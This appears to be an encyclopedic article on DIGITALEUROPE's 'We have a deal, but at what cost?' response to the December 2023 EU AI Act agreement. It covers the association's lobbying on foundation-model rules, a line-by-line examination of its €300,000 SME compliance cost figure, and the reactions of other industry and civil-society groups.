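# DIGITALEUROPE's "We have a deal, but at what cost?" response to the EU AI Act

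## DIGITALEUROPE and the AI Act before the deal, 2021 to December 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments reached a political agreement on it on 8 December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels trade association for the technology industry, responded to the agreement with a short statement titled "We have a deal, but at what cost?". In it, the director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, objected to the rules on foundation models, the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, and warned about the cost of compliance. The association had been warning about costs since at least December 2022, but its objection to the foundation-model rules came later and hardened quickly in the autumn of 2023.

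### Whom DIGITALEUROPE represents

DIGITALEUROPE's members are national trade associations and individual companies. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act trilogues* (2023), a position paper of 16 October 2023, lists 41 associations and 105 corporations and puts the number of businesses they represent at over 45,000. The associations include Bitkom and ZVEI in Germany, Numeum in France, and non-EU bodies in Norway, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The corporations include European industrial and software firms (Airbus, Bosch, Ericsson, SAP, Siemens), banks and drug makers such as ING and Roche, and Asian companies such as Huawei, Samsung and Sony. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were also members. Membership has grown steadily, from 82 corporations and 39 associations in a brochure published in the month of the Commission's proposal (DIGITALEUROPE, 2021) to 134 corporations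 and 45 associations in 2026 (DIGITALEUROPE, *Mission & Values*).

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, has called DIGITALEUROPE a lobby for "Big Tech". DIGITALEUROPE (2026) rejected that description, replying that large technology companies are "a small part of a broad membership base". This is correct by number of members. For the dispute over foundation models, though, it matters more which members were building such models, and on the 2023 list those included Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, the start-ups that the French and German governments hoped would succeed, were not corporate members, although either could have belonged to a national association.

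Organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their spending in the public Transparency Register. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) uses this data to put the digital sector's annual lobbying at over €113 million, up from €97 million in 2021. That total covers 651 companies and business associations, with no separate figure for DIGITALEUROPE. A 2025 update, which The Brussels Times covered in *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*, put the total at €151 million and DIGITALEUROPE among the ten largest spenders. Bonefeld-Dahl attributed the association's growth to the spread of digital technology in manufacturing, defence, healthcare and other industries. The association had a seat on the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI in 2019, two years before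 the Commission proposed the AI Act.

### The risk-based approach, the trilogue and foundation models

The Act sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the levels. Most systems, such as spam filters, carry no obligations. Chatbots must let people know they are dealing with a machine. High-risk systems, such as recruitment software and AI-based medical devices, must meet requirements on risk mitigation, data quality, logging, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A few practices, including social scoring, are banned. In its impact assessment, the Commission assumed that about 10 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk, though DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that the share would be far larger in medical technology.

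A trilogue is the closed negotiation in which Parliament and the Council (the member governments) settle the text of a law, with the Commission as mediator. It begins after each has adopted its own position. The Council adopted its position on the AI Act in December 2022 and Parliament followed in June 2023, so the trilogue filled the second half of 2023. The public does not see the drafts, but well-connected companies sometimes do. For example, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reproduces a Microsoft position paper of 13 October 2023 that responds to a negotiating proposal four days before the press reported the proposal.

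A foundation model is a model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The term comes from a Stanford University paper; the final law calls such a model a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. These models are hard to fit into a law about uses, because the same model can summarise a novel or rank job applicants. Lawmakers could leave all the duties with whichever company puts the model to a risky use, or give the developer duties too, since only the developer knows how it trained the model and what the training data contained. DIGITALEUROPE always preferred to keep most duties with the companies that deploy the systems, but the additional duties it would accept for developers changed during 2023.

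### From the Commission's proposal to Parliament's vote

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*. For the next year and a half, the argument was mostly about which uses should count as high-risk and whether companies or outside bodies should check compliance. DIGITALEUROPE later complained that the Commission's impact assessment had not analysed rules for general-purpose AI and that there was little data on what they would cost. The complaint is fair, but the lack of evidence weakens any confident prediction of heavy damage as much as it weakens the case for the rules.

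The Council adopted its position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), certain high-risk requirements would extend to general-purpose systems that could be built into high-risk ones. These requirements would not apply directly; a later implementing act would specify how they applied, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment.

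The day before, on 5 December, DIGITALEUROPE and its national associations published their recommendations in *The AI Act* (2022), a mild document. The signatories supported the Act's objectives and its focus on high-risk uses, credited the Council with increasing legal certainty, and asked that companies be free to divide responsibilities among themselves by contract. They mentioned general-purpose AI only in passing, as a recent development that called for further refinement of who does what. They already warned about cost, estimating that a firm of 50 people would spend well over €300,000 to place one AI product on the market. Bitkom, the German member, was blunter. Its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), published nine days later, opposed bringing general-purpose AI into the Act at all, because doing so "undermines the risk-based approach".

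In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk, which would have covered ChatGPT. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 67 meetings between lobbyists and members of Parliament on AI that month, the most of any month that year. It credits the lobbying with Parliament's later decision to drop high-risk status for general-purpose AI and write a separate, lighter set of duties for foundation models. The timing is consistent with that, but the conservative member Axel Voss had also publicly objected that the March proposal would label many harmless activities high-risk, so lobbying may not be the whole explanation.

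A new Article 28b set out the separate duties. A provider of any foundation model would have to demonstrate to the authorities the reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The article also covered data governance, cybersecurity and energy-efficient design. Providers of generative models, which produce text or images, would also have to disclose that their content was machine-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. These duties applied whatever the model's eventual use, and Parliament's exemption for open-source software did not cover foundation models.

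DIGITALEUROPE reacted calmly when two parliamentary committees approved the amendments on 11 May. In its *Reaction to the AI Act vote in committee* (2023), Bonefeld-Dahl commented that "at first glance, the text today strikes a good balance". She asked for guidance for smaller companies, harmonised standards (technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance) and a trial of the rules on real companies before the rules took effect.

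The full Parliament approved its text on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its legislative summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. In DIGITALEUROPE's *'A text we can work with'* (2023), Bonefeld-Dahl called the result "something we can work with and a good basis for further discussions". She found the scope more precise, although wider, and thought it right that deployers of high-risk uses carry most of the obligations on general-purpose AI. She also welcomed the text's provision for self-assessment, which let a provider in a high-risk area conclude for itself that its system posed no significant risk and notify the authorities, who then had three months to object.

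The only concern she stated was "two extra assessments", on fundamental rights and on sustainability, which she considered unnecessary burdens. She did not single out Article 28b, the most discussed new provision in the text, which set duties for foundation models. So six months before the deal, the association was not publicly treating those duties as a threat to European AI.

### The autumn dispute

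The October position paper was the first detailed criticism. DIGITALEUROPE now wrote that most of Article 28b risked being disproportionate. It argued that risks depend on context and use, and that companies building on a model shape its use through their own decisions, so the model's developer cannot mitigate every risk of every downstream system. Any duties on the developer should therefore be limited to addressing model-level risks it can control and supplying documentation to those companies. The association accepted that "some level of risk management, due process, data governance and cybersecurity are essential", provided that the requirements stayed general.

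This holds for a biased hiring tool, where much depends on how an employer sets it up. It holds less well for what a model can do in anyone's hands, such as helping with a cyberattack, or for flaws in training data that no customer can inspect. DIGITALEUROPE conceded that such risks exist when it used the phrase "model-level risks". At this point it disagreed with Parliament about how many there were and how exact the duties should be. Documentation was also lacking. A Stanford study that Corporate Europe Observatory cites found that providers rarely disclosed adequate information about their models' data, computing power and deployment.

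DIGITALEUROPE also wanted open-source foundation models exempt from all but minimal provisions, and it thought the copyright summary did not belong in a law about health, safety and fundamental rights. It now wanted companies to keep their self-assessments on file instead of submitting them to authorities, who might otherwise receive hundreds of notifications a month. It asked for at least 48 months before the Act applied.

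Meanwhile, the negotiators were moving towards a tiered compromise. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, negotiated for the governments. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *Digital Transformation Notes* (2023), the plan would require every foundation model to meet transparency obligations and comply with EU copyright law, while "very capable foundation models" would also undergo regular vetting by independent auditors. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the upper tier. Corporate Europe Observatory names five of them, and four (Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) were DIGITALEUROPE members. Microsoft argued for regulating only the most capable models, while Google asked the negotiators to reject the upper tier.

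According to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*, the compromise stalled on 10 November, when Germany, France and Italy strongly opposed Parliament's approach. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over their opposition. The three governments then set out their alternative in a "non-paper", an informal discussion document, which reached the press on 19 November in Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023).

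In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), France, Germany and Italy argued that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and any two-tier approach, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to publish a model card describing each model. The card would give, for instance, the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), the intended use and limits, the results of studies on bias, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. An AI governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could set up penalties only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements over an observation period without correcting the breaches, and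 only after a further impact assessment.

Industrial policy contributed to this. Mistral AI had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister and adviser to the company, had written that the foundation-model provisions would in practice prohibit European language models.

DIGITALEUROPE backed the three governments within days in a joint letter of 23 November, *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), signed by Bonefeld-Dahl and 32 national associations. All 32 appear on DIGITALEUROPE's membership list from the previous month, so the letter shows agreement within the association, not a wider coalition. Nine national members did not sign, including the Belgian, Norwegian, Swiss and British associations. No company signed in its own name.

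The signatories' central demand was that the Act limit its rules for foundation models to transparency. They backed the "recent moves by Member States" towards this, and asked that the rules focus on sharing information along the value chain and leave companies free to allocate responsibilities among themselves. They rejected the upper tier, arguing that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable" or "high-impact". They also argued that existing copyright law was enough. They wanted the Act to remove overlaps with sectoral legislation such as the Medical Devices Regulation, and repeated the €300,000 estimate.

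The tone had changed more than the principles. The letter contrasts the 8 per cent of European companies using AI with the EU's target of 75 per cent by 2030, and pleads with legislators not to regulate new European developers "out of existence before they get a chance to scale". In June the same director general had been ready to work with a text that applied Article 28b to all of them. The signatories also wrote that a broad alliance of industry and civil society supported the risk-based approach. That support was real for the approach in general, but it did not extend to leaving model developers with almost no duties. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, had criticised even Parliament's version for covering such systems only "to a limited extent".

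### The terms of 8 December

The last round of negotiations began on the afternoon of Wednesday 6 December. Foundation models were among the first issues the negotiators settled, in an opening session that lasted 22 hours. They continued to negotiate the remaining disputes, largely over police use of AI, until late on Friday 8 December, or early Saturday according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The EU's AI Act* (2023).

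The terms are in Parliament's press release, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Providers of all GPAI models must draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish detailed summaries of the content they used for training. For high-impact models with systemic risk, providers must also:

- evaluate the model, and assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- conduct adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model fail or misbehave;
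- report serious incidents to the Commission;
- ensure cybersecurity, and report on energy efficiency.

Until harmonised standards exist, these providers may rely on codes of practice to comply. A new AI Office inside the Commission supervises the GPAI rules.

Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed over that of France, Germany and Italy. Its earlier report, *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe's co-legislators are pulling out*, had described the outcome as close to a Commission compromise between the Spanish tiers and the codes of conduct. The deal's terms fit the earlier report better. The three governments failed to replace binding rules with codes or to prevent a second tier. Parliament gave up the broad risk duties that Article 28b would have placed on every foundation model and kept equivalent duties only for the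 most powerful.

The lower tier was close to what DIGITALEUROPE had asked for in November, apart from the training-data summary. The systemic-risk tier was what the 33 signatories had opposed. The final law presumes that a model belongs in that tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. These operations can be counted, which partly answers the signatories' claim that nobody could measure such a category, but the count is only a stand-in for capability. Their other objection, that the category would not be future-proof, is stronger against a fixed threshold because developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computation.

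The association got a much shorter transition period than it wanted. Most of the Act was to apply 24 months after entry into force, half the 48 months the association had requested in its October paper, and the European Commission gave the rules on general-purpose AI only 12 months.

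## The statement of 8 December 2023 and its €300,000 figure

DIGITALEUROPE's response to the deal is about 300 words long. Its published heading is "A milestone agreement, but at what cost?", and the quotation from Bonefeld-Dahl opens with "We have a deal, but at what cost?"

In DIGITALEUROPE's *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023), Bonefeld-Dahl said that the association had fully supported rules based on the uses of AI, but that a "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" had overturned this approach. She expected compliance to take a lot of resources, on top of other new laws such as the Data Act, which governs access to data from connected products. She expected companies to spend this money on lawyers instead of AI engineers. She worried most about small software companies with no experience of product legislation, and wanted Europe to find ways to compensate companies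 for the extra burden.

The rest of the text is milder. DIGITALEUROPE wrote that the Act could still help innovation and the uptake of AI "if done right", and looked to the technical drafting over the following weeks to settle the remaining issues. It closed with its only number, saying that compliance would cost a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) of 50 people around €300,000, according to the study supporting the Commission's impact assessment. The EU defines an SME as a business that has fewer than 250 staff and stays under set financial limits.

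The €300,000 figure is an estimate for high-risk systems, made before the EU institutions had proposed any rules for foundation models. DIGITALEUROPE supported the approach behind the high-risk rules. Its main objection was to the foundation-model rules, and it gave no estimate of what those would cost developers.

### How late the foundation-model rules came

Parliament had voted in June to regulate foundation models, and DIGITALEUROPE named them as one of two remaining "sticking points" in its joint letter two weeks before the deal, so the decision to regulate them was not last-minute. Only the two-tier design came late. "Last-minute" is fair if it refers to that design, although the French, German and Italian proposal that DIGITALEUROPE backed in November was at least as abrupt.

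The complaint that the deal abandoned the risk-based approach is partly right. The duties for high-risk systems still depended on use, but the systemic-risk tier applies to a model because of its capabilities, regardless of its use. This regulates a technology in the sense Bonefeld-Dahl meant. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether capabilities are a risk in themselves, and the association had partly accepted in October that they are.

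### Where the €300,000 comes from

In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of the planned law. They worked at the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The Commission had not yet published its proposal, so they used the EU's medical device rules as their model.

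Those rules require a conformity assessment, a check before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. An independent organisation called a notified body often carries it out. The notified body can examine each product, which Renda and colleagues put at a cost of €16,800 to €23,000 per AI system. But experts told them that notified bodies seldom if ever do this for software, because they cannot test it exhaustively and fear the legal consequences of missing a defect. More realistically, the company sets up a quality management system (QMS), meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. The notified body then audits the QMS and reviews each product's paperwork.

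The €300,000 figure is for the QMS option. It is based on two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips, who described a company of 100 employees launching one medical device. Renda and colleagues showed his estimates to a workshop of companies and other experts, where six of eleven respondents thought them the most realistic. The estimates of one expert from a heavily regulated industry, supported by a small majority at one workshop, are a thin basis for a figure about the whole economy.

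To adapt the numbers to smaller firms, Renda and colleagues divided them into fixed costs, which every firm pays, and variable costs, which rise with the number of staff:

total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (staff ÷ 100)

The estimate treats half the cost of most items as fixed. The annual audit and the salary of the person who runs the QMS are entirely fixed, and staff training is entirely variable. For a firm without a QMS, the fixed costs total €167,100 to €235,625, and the variable costs €97,300 to €165,825. A firm of 50 people pays all of the fixed costs and half of the variable ones, or about €216,000 to €319,000. The table shows what the money would buy.

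| First-year cost for a firm of 50 without a QMS | Low (€) | High (€) | Goes to an outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the QMS | 60,100 | 120,100 | No |
| Training staff | 800 | 800 | No |
| Audit of the QMS | 24,400 | 48,800 | Yes |
| Setting up an information security system | 22,500 | 22,500 | No |
| Audit of the information security system | 24,400 | 24,400 | Yes |
| Documenting the QMS | 2,400 | 2,400 | No |
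| Documenting the product | 7,500 | 22,500 | No |
| Review of the product documentation | 2,300 | 5,600 | Yes |
| Annual audit | 9,000 | 9,000 | Yes |
| One full-time employee to run the QMS | 62,400 | 62,400 | No |
| Total | 215,800 | 318,500 | |

DIGITALEUROPE's "around €300,000" does come from the study, but from the upper part of the range, whose midpoint is about €267,000. The December wording is more accurate than the November letter's in two ways. The letter cited the same page for "well over €300,000", an amount the range barely reaches. It also called the figure "the Commission's own data", although the study carries a notice that it reflects only its authors' views.

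But the December statement doesn't mention that the estimate applies to one high-risk product, in the first year, at a firm that has never had a QMS. A firm of 50 that already has one would pay €159,000 to €202,000. Even this looks high, because it includes the €62,400 salary, and Renda and colleagues wrote elsewhere that for such firms this cost is indistinguishable from normal business. Without the salary, the range falls to about €97,000 to €140,000. A second product is also much cheaper than the first, as its documentation and review would cost a firm of 50 about €10,000 to €28,000 on the study's numbers.

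Renda and colleagues expected SMEs to face high one-off costs because small software companies often lack a quality management system (QMS). They thought the expense might deter new entrants from developing high-risk systems. Many software-only companies had just faced the same problem under the new medical device rules. This supports Bonefeld-Dahl's worry about firms new to product legislation, which is the best-founded part of her statement. Renda and colleagues still expected a moderate effect on the survival of SMEs if the law covered only high-risk systems. They also noted that firms buying a certified, standardised system would not pay directly for its assessment.

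### Adjusting the figure to the final law

The largest correction is to Renda and colleagues' assumption that a notified body would check every high-risk system. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, in the version before the 2026 amendments, providers carry out the check themselves for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. These include education and recruitment. In the eighth area, biometrics, providers can do the check themselves if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications in full. AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices, follows the procedure in that legislation, which may involve a notified body.

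A firm that assesses itself avoids the four auditor lines in the table, which total about €60,000 to €88,000. Subtracting them leaves €156,000 to €231,000 for a firm of 50 without a QMS. Renda and colleagues did not publish this range, but it follows from their line items. For a self-assessing firm that already has a QMS and someone to run it, the same subtraction leaves only about €37,000 to €52,000. The medical device maker, whose costs Cobbaert was describing, might still need the auditors, but most established companies in that industry have a QMS.

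Other corrections push the figure up:

- **Wages.** Renda and colleagues valued staff time at €32 an hour, or €62,400 a year for a full-time employee. Most experts at the workshop thought this too low for AI specialists. Doubling the rate would add at least €66,000 for a firm of 50 without a QMS, enough to cancel most or all of the saving on auditors.
- **The requirements themselves.** The €300,000 covers the QMS and the conformity assessment. Renda and colleagues calculated separately what it costs to meet the requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight and accuracy. For an average system that costs €170,000 to develop, they arrived at €29,277, or 17 per cent, if the company was doing none of this already.
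- **Delay.** A company that has to wait for a certificate loses sales in the meantime. Renda and colleagues called this a major cost but put no price on it.
- **Legal advice.** They left out external lawyers, because nobody could yet tell how many hours a company would need. Hourly fees ranged from €250 to €1,600, and the companies they surveyed considered legal costs important, especially for SMEs.

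Bonefeld-Dahl may be right, in her remark about lawyers and engineers, that legal bills would be large, but because of the last omission, the €300,000 figure is not evidence of that. Setting up the QMS and employing someone to run it account for 57 per cent of the total at both ends of the range, and most of the rest goes to auditors and information security.

These corrections show that the cost varies several-fold with the type of product and what the firm already has in place. They do not show that €300,000 is too high or too low for every firm. A 50-person company selling recruitment software without a quality management system might plausibly pay €200,000 or more in the first year. Most companies that use AI have no high-risk product to certify and would pay none of these costs.

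The Commission's official numbers were far lower. Its *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* puts the one-off costs per application at €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 for verifying compliance. Haataja and Bryson pointed out in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission used the study as its main source but excluded some categories of cost. One was the QMS. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff thought it would be "misleading" to include the QMS because most companies making AI systems already had one. That assumption is reasonable for makers of medical devices but poor for the small software firms Bonefeld-Dahl had in mind. For those firms, the study is the better source, and DIGITALEUROPE had good reason to use it.

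The study and the deal both partly addressed her question about compensation. Some participants at the 2020 workshop suggested platforms through which SMEs could share the cost of a QMS, and others pointed to Singapore, which subsidises testing for small firms. The deal provides for regulatory sandboxes, where start-ups can develop and test systems in real-world conditions before release (Meyer, 2023, *A lot of people aren’t happy with Europe’s new AI Act*), but these do not pay for a QMS.

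### An earlier dispute over the same study

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the US think tank ITIF, had already used this study in 2021 to warn of much greater damage than DIGITALEUROPE did. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also forecast that AI investment would fall by almost 20 per cent. A small business with €10 million in turnover would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40 per cent of its profits.

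CEPS, the think tank behind the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the €31 billion probably came from applying the 17 per cent compliance cost to all AI investment in the EU. The main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10 per cent of the total. The 17 per cent also holds only for companies that don't already meet any of the requirements, and most companies would, for example, test a product's accuracy before selling it. With both corrections, the study's upper estimates for 2021 to 2025 add up to about €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with conformity assessment.

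Mueller defended the estimate in an exchange that Tech Monitor published, calling the 10 per cent assumption arbitrary and arguing that sectors making up 35 per cent of the economy were exposed. The Commission replied that the Act covers particular applications within those sectors. CEPS made the same point, noting that in education, only systems that assess students or decide on their admission are high-risk. Mueller was right that the 10 per cent was an assumption without data behind it, but counting whole sectors is a worse method, since most AI in a school or a bank is not used for the purposes the Act lists.

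CEPS has a weaker case on the €400,000 figure. It replied that its figures were €193,000 to €330,000 for setting up a QMS and assessing one product, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance, and suggested that Mueller had added them up. But the study contains the same sum, with a maximum of €401,450 for the first year. Mueller's error was applying it to a small business when the study gives it for a firm of 100 people, as the Commission pointed out. The Commission also called a firm building a QMS from scratch a "truly exceptional case". Mueller answered that if established companies already had a QMS, the law would favour them over newcomers, which is a good argument and close to Bonefeld-Dahl's.

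DIGITALEUROPE was careful compared with these claims. It used the estimate for the right size of firm, named the right document and did not extrapolate to the whole economy. CEPS called the QMS costs "relevant costs, especially for SMEs". But more than two years before the statement, CEPS had also explained that only providers of high-risk systems need a QMS and that only a firm without one pays the full amount. DIGITALEUROPE repeated the number without either qualification. It has kept using the study since then. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) cites it for an initial cost of €320,000.

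### What the foundation-model rules would cost

The costs of the foundation-model rules fall first on the models' developers, and an SME that builds a high-risk product on another company's model might even save money because of the rules. Renda and colleagues had noted that a firm using someone else's AI system may not have the training data or records it needs to show compliance. Parliament's Article 28b required developers to supply documentation for this purpose, and the December deal kept a documentation duty.

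The only detailed estimate of those costs at the time came from supporters of regulation. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), published shortly before the final negotiations, estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b for models trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. The think tank chose this text because it was the strictest under consideration. Compliance would cost about €0.8 million per model at the lower end of that range, or 1.34 per cent of the investment in the model, and about €1.4 million at the upper end, or 0.07 per cent.

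The estimate has three parts. For internal evaluation, The Future Society assumed five extra employees on San Francisco salaries, working for three months on a model of 10^24 FLOP and a third longer for each tenfold increase in computation. For external evaluation, it assumed experts at $3,000 a day and a chance of failing the first time that rises from 10 per cent for the smallest models to 90 per cent for the largest. Technical documentation and a QMS add a flat €360,000, of which €330,000 is the top QMS figure from the 2021 study. Both sides of the argument were therefore relying on Cobbaert's numbers for a medical device company.

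The Future Society deliberately made these assumptions about staff and fees generous. The percentages are low mainly because the investment is so large. The think tank put it at €457 million for GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, including the full purchase price of about 25,000 specialised chips. A developer can reuse those chips for other models, and one that rents computing power pays much less for a single model. Accounting for either would raise the percentage but not the compliance cost in euros. The estimate also leaves out some duties in Article 28b, including data governance and the copyright summary.

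The Future Society concluded that such costs were negligible and recommended binding rules, starting at 10^24 FLOP, that were stricter than those under negotiation. It had an interest in a low figure, as DIGITALEUROPE had in a high one, but even if the true cost were five times its estimate, it would stay below 7 per cent of the investment in every case examined. At 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for the systemic-risk tier in the final law, the estimate is just under €1 million, or 0.42 per cent of the investment.

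The calculation is of little use for judging the effect on developers of models below 10^24 FLOP. Article 28b applied to them too, and a flat cost of €360,000 could be a serious burden for a start-up with a few million euros. This would have been the strongest reason for DIGITALEUROPE's concern about young European developers, but the December deal removed much of the problem by reserving evaluation and adversarial testing for the upper tier. Mistral AI, the best-known of these developers, was also well funded. Meyer reported in the week of the deal that it had raised another €385 million.

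## How other industry groups and civil society received the same deal

Most of the industry associations that responded between 8 and 13 December 2023 criticized the deal, but only some shared DIGITALEUROPE's complaint that the Act now regulated a technology instead of its uses. An association of small digital firms, the kind Bonefeld-Dahl worried about most, welcomed the rules for the largest models. Consumer and human rights groups mostly thought the Act was too weak, often on police surveillance, which the industry groups did not discuss.

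### Groups that shared the complaint

CCIA Europe is the Brussels office of a US trade association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, according to Meyer. In *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023), CCIA Europe regretted that the text "largely departs from the sensible risk-based approach" of the Commission's proposal. It objected to stringent obligations on developers of technology that many other systems depend on. Daniel Friedlaender, who heads the office, said speed seemed to have "prevailed over quality", with "potentially disastrous consequences for the European economy". The association also warned of a possible exodus of AI companies and talent.

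CCIA Europe gave no figures for these predictions. The exodus is also less likely than it sounds, because the Act covers companies outside the EU if their AI systems are on the EU market or affect people there. The Commission explained this in its Q&A on the deal, available in EuPC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A start-up that moved to London or San Francisco would still have to comply to sell to European customers.

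DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, made the same complaint more briefly. Its director general, Siada El Ramly, said that the approach failed "to consider the specificities of the technology" and showed no clear understanding of where one technology ends and another begins (DOT Europe, 2023). The statement is dated 7 December, a day before the negotiators finished, yet it refers to an agreement they had "just announced". Either the date is wrong or El Ramly was responding to the foundation-model rules before the whole deal was done.

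The harshest of these reactions came from Germany's Bitkom (2023), whose chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, called the deal a political success "at the expense of the economy and society". He objected that the Act regulated general-purpose models "as a technology in themselves, regardless of the specific application". He welcomed codes of practice, which can change as the technology does, but argued that the deal left only a small part of the requirements to them and fixed the rest in law, where changes are slow and difficult. This concern is reasonable for the duties themselves, but it applies less to the threshold for the systemic-risk tier, which the Commission can change without reopening the whole Act.

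These associations are not independent of one another. Bitkom and all four companies Meyer names as CCIA members belonged to DIGITALEUROPE, and Rohleder had signed its joint letter in November. On 27 November, CCIA, DOT Europe and four other technology associations had also issued a joint statement on foundation models, *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (DOT Europe, 2023). DIGITALEUROPE did not sign it, but its own letter, published four days earlier, defends existing copyright law in almost the same words. Both texts refer to the "text and data mining exemption and corresponding opt-out for rightsholders".

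The two texts differ on measurement. DIGITALEUROPE wrote that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable". The six associations in the DOT Europe statement asked that any measure reflect the scientific consensus and follow consultation with experts, which implies that a workable measure might exist. They also wanted the Act to create a formal mechanism for model providers to share information with the companies using their models.

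Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF went further than any of the associations. He said legislators should have "hit pause on any legislation" until they better understood AI, because bad laws are usually harder to fix than technology (Reuters, 2023). Meyer noted that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Google and Apple fund ITIF.

### Haste and unclear law

BusinessEurope represents national business federations across all industries. Its director general, Markus J. Beyrer, said that Europe needed a rulebook on AI and that the deal was a positive step (BusinessEurope, 2023). He worried that the negotiators had rushed such a complex law and left many questions open, and that the resulting legal uncertainty might hold back investment. The statement did not mention foundation models.

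AmCham EU, which speaks for American companies in Europe, was milder still. Its *Balancing the AI Act* (2023) called the deal a "critical milestone" and asked legislators to keep innovation at the forefront when they settled the remaining issues in technical meetings. BSA, a software industry association, had signed the joint statement of 27 November, but its policy director, Matteo Quattrocchi, told Reuters only that the technical details would be fundamental.

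The complaint about unclear law was well founded at the time, because no final text existed. Civil society groups made it too. Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions* warned that nobody could judge the bans and exceptions before seeing their wording. The following weeks of drafting could resolve that complaint, but not DIGITALEUROPE's objection to regulating models at all, which was a disagreement about policy.

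### The argument that small firms need rules for large models

The European AI Forum represents more than 2,000 AI entrepreneurs through nine national organisations, including Hub France IA and Germany's KI Bundesverband. Its members are closer than most of DIGITALEUROPE's to the young European innovators the November letter was meant to protect. In *EAIF welcomes Landmark Agreement on AI Act* (2023), the forum congratulated the negotiators and said it expected the Act to create legal certainty. Its vice president, Jeannette Gorzala, was pleased that the negotiators had adopted several of the forum's recommendations. The forum also welcomed the exemption for research, the testing of high-risk systems under real conditions, and fines that take a company's size into account.

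The forum's one reservation about foundation models concerned the separation of ordinary general-purpose models from those with systemic risk. Its president, Daniel Abbou, said the forum was "still critical" of this separation but did not explain why. The forum also observed that the rules were in some respects softer than Parliament's original position.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, published a paper just before the final negotiations in response to the French, German and Italian proposal for self-regulation. *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* argues that if the law places no duties on the large companies that supply ready-made models, they can shift responsibility for compliance to the smaller firms that adapt those models into products. Small firms would then face high costs just to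 enter the market. The Alliance therefore wanted the largest providers to undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance welcomed deregulation for start-ups and medium-sized companies that develop models. Its president, Oliver Grün, thought models should "only be regulated if they dominate the market". To identify dominant models, the Alliance proposed thresholds for computing power, end users and business users, following the approach of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms.

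This directly answers DIGITALEUROPE, which had cited SMEs' costs as a reason to limit the rules for models. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker supported the reasoning behind this answer in *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). He used the idea of the "least-cost avoider", which holds that the law should place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A model's developer can fix a flaw once, while a thousand companies using the model would each have to deal with it separately.

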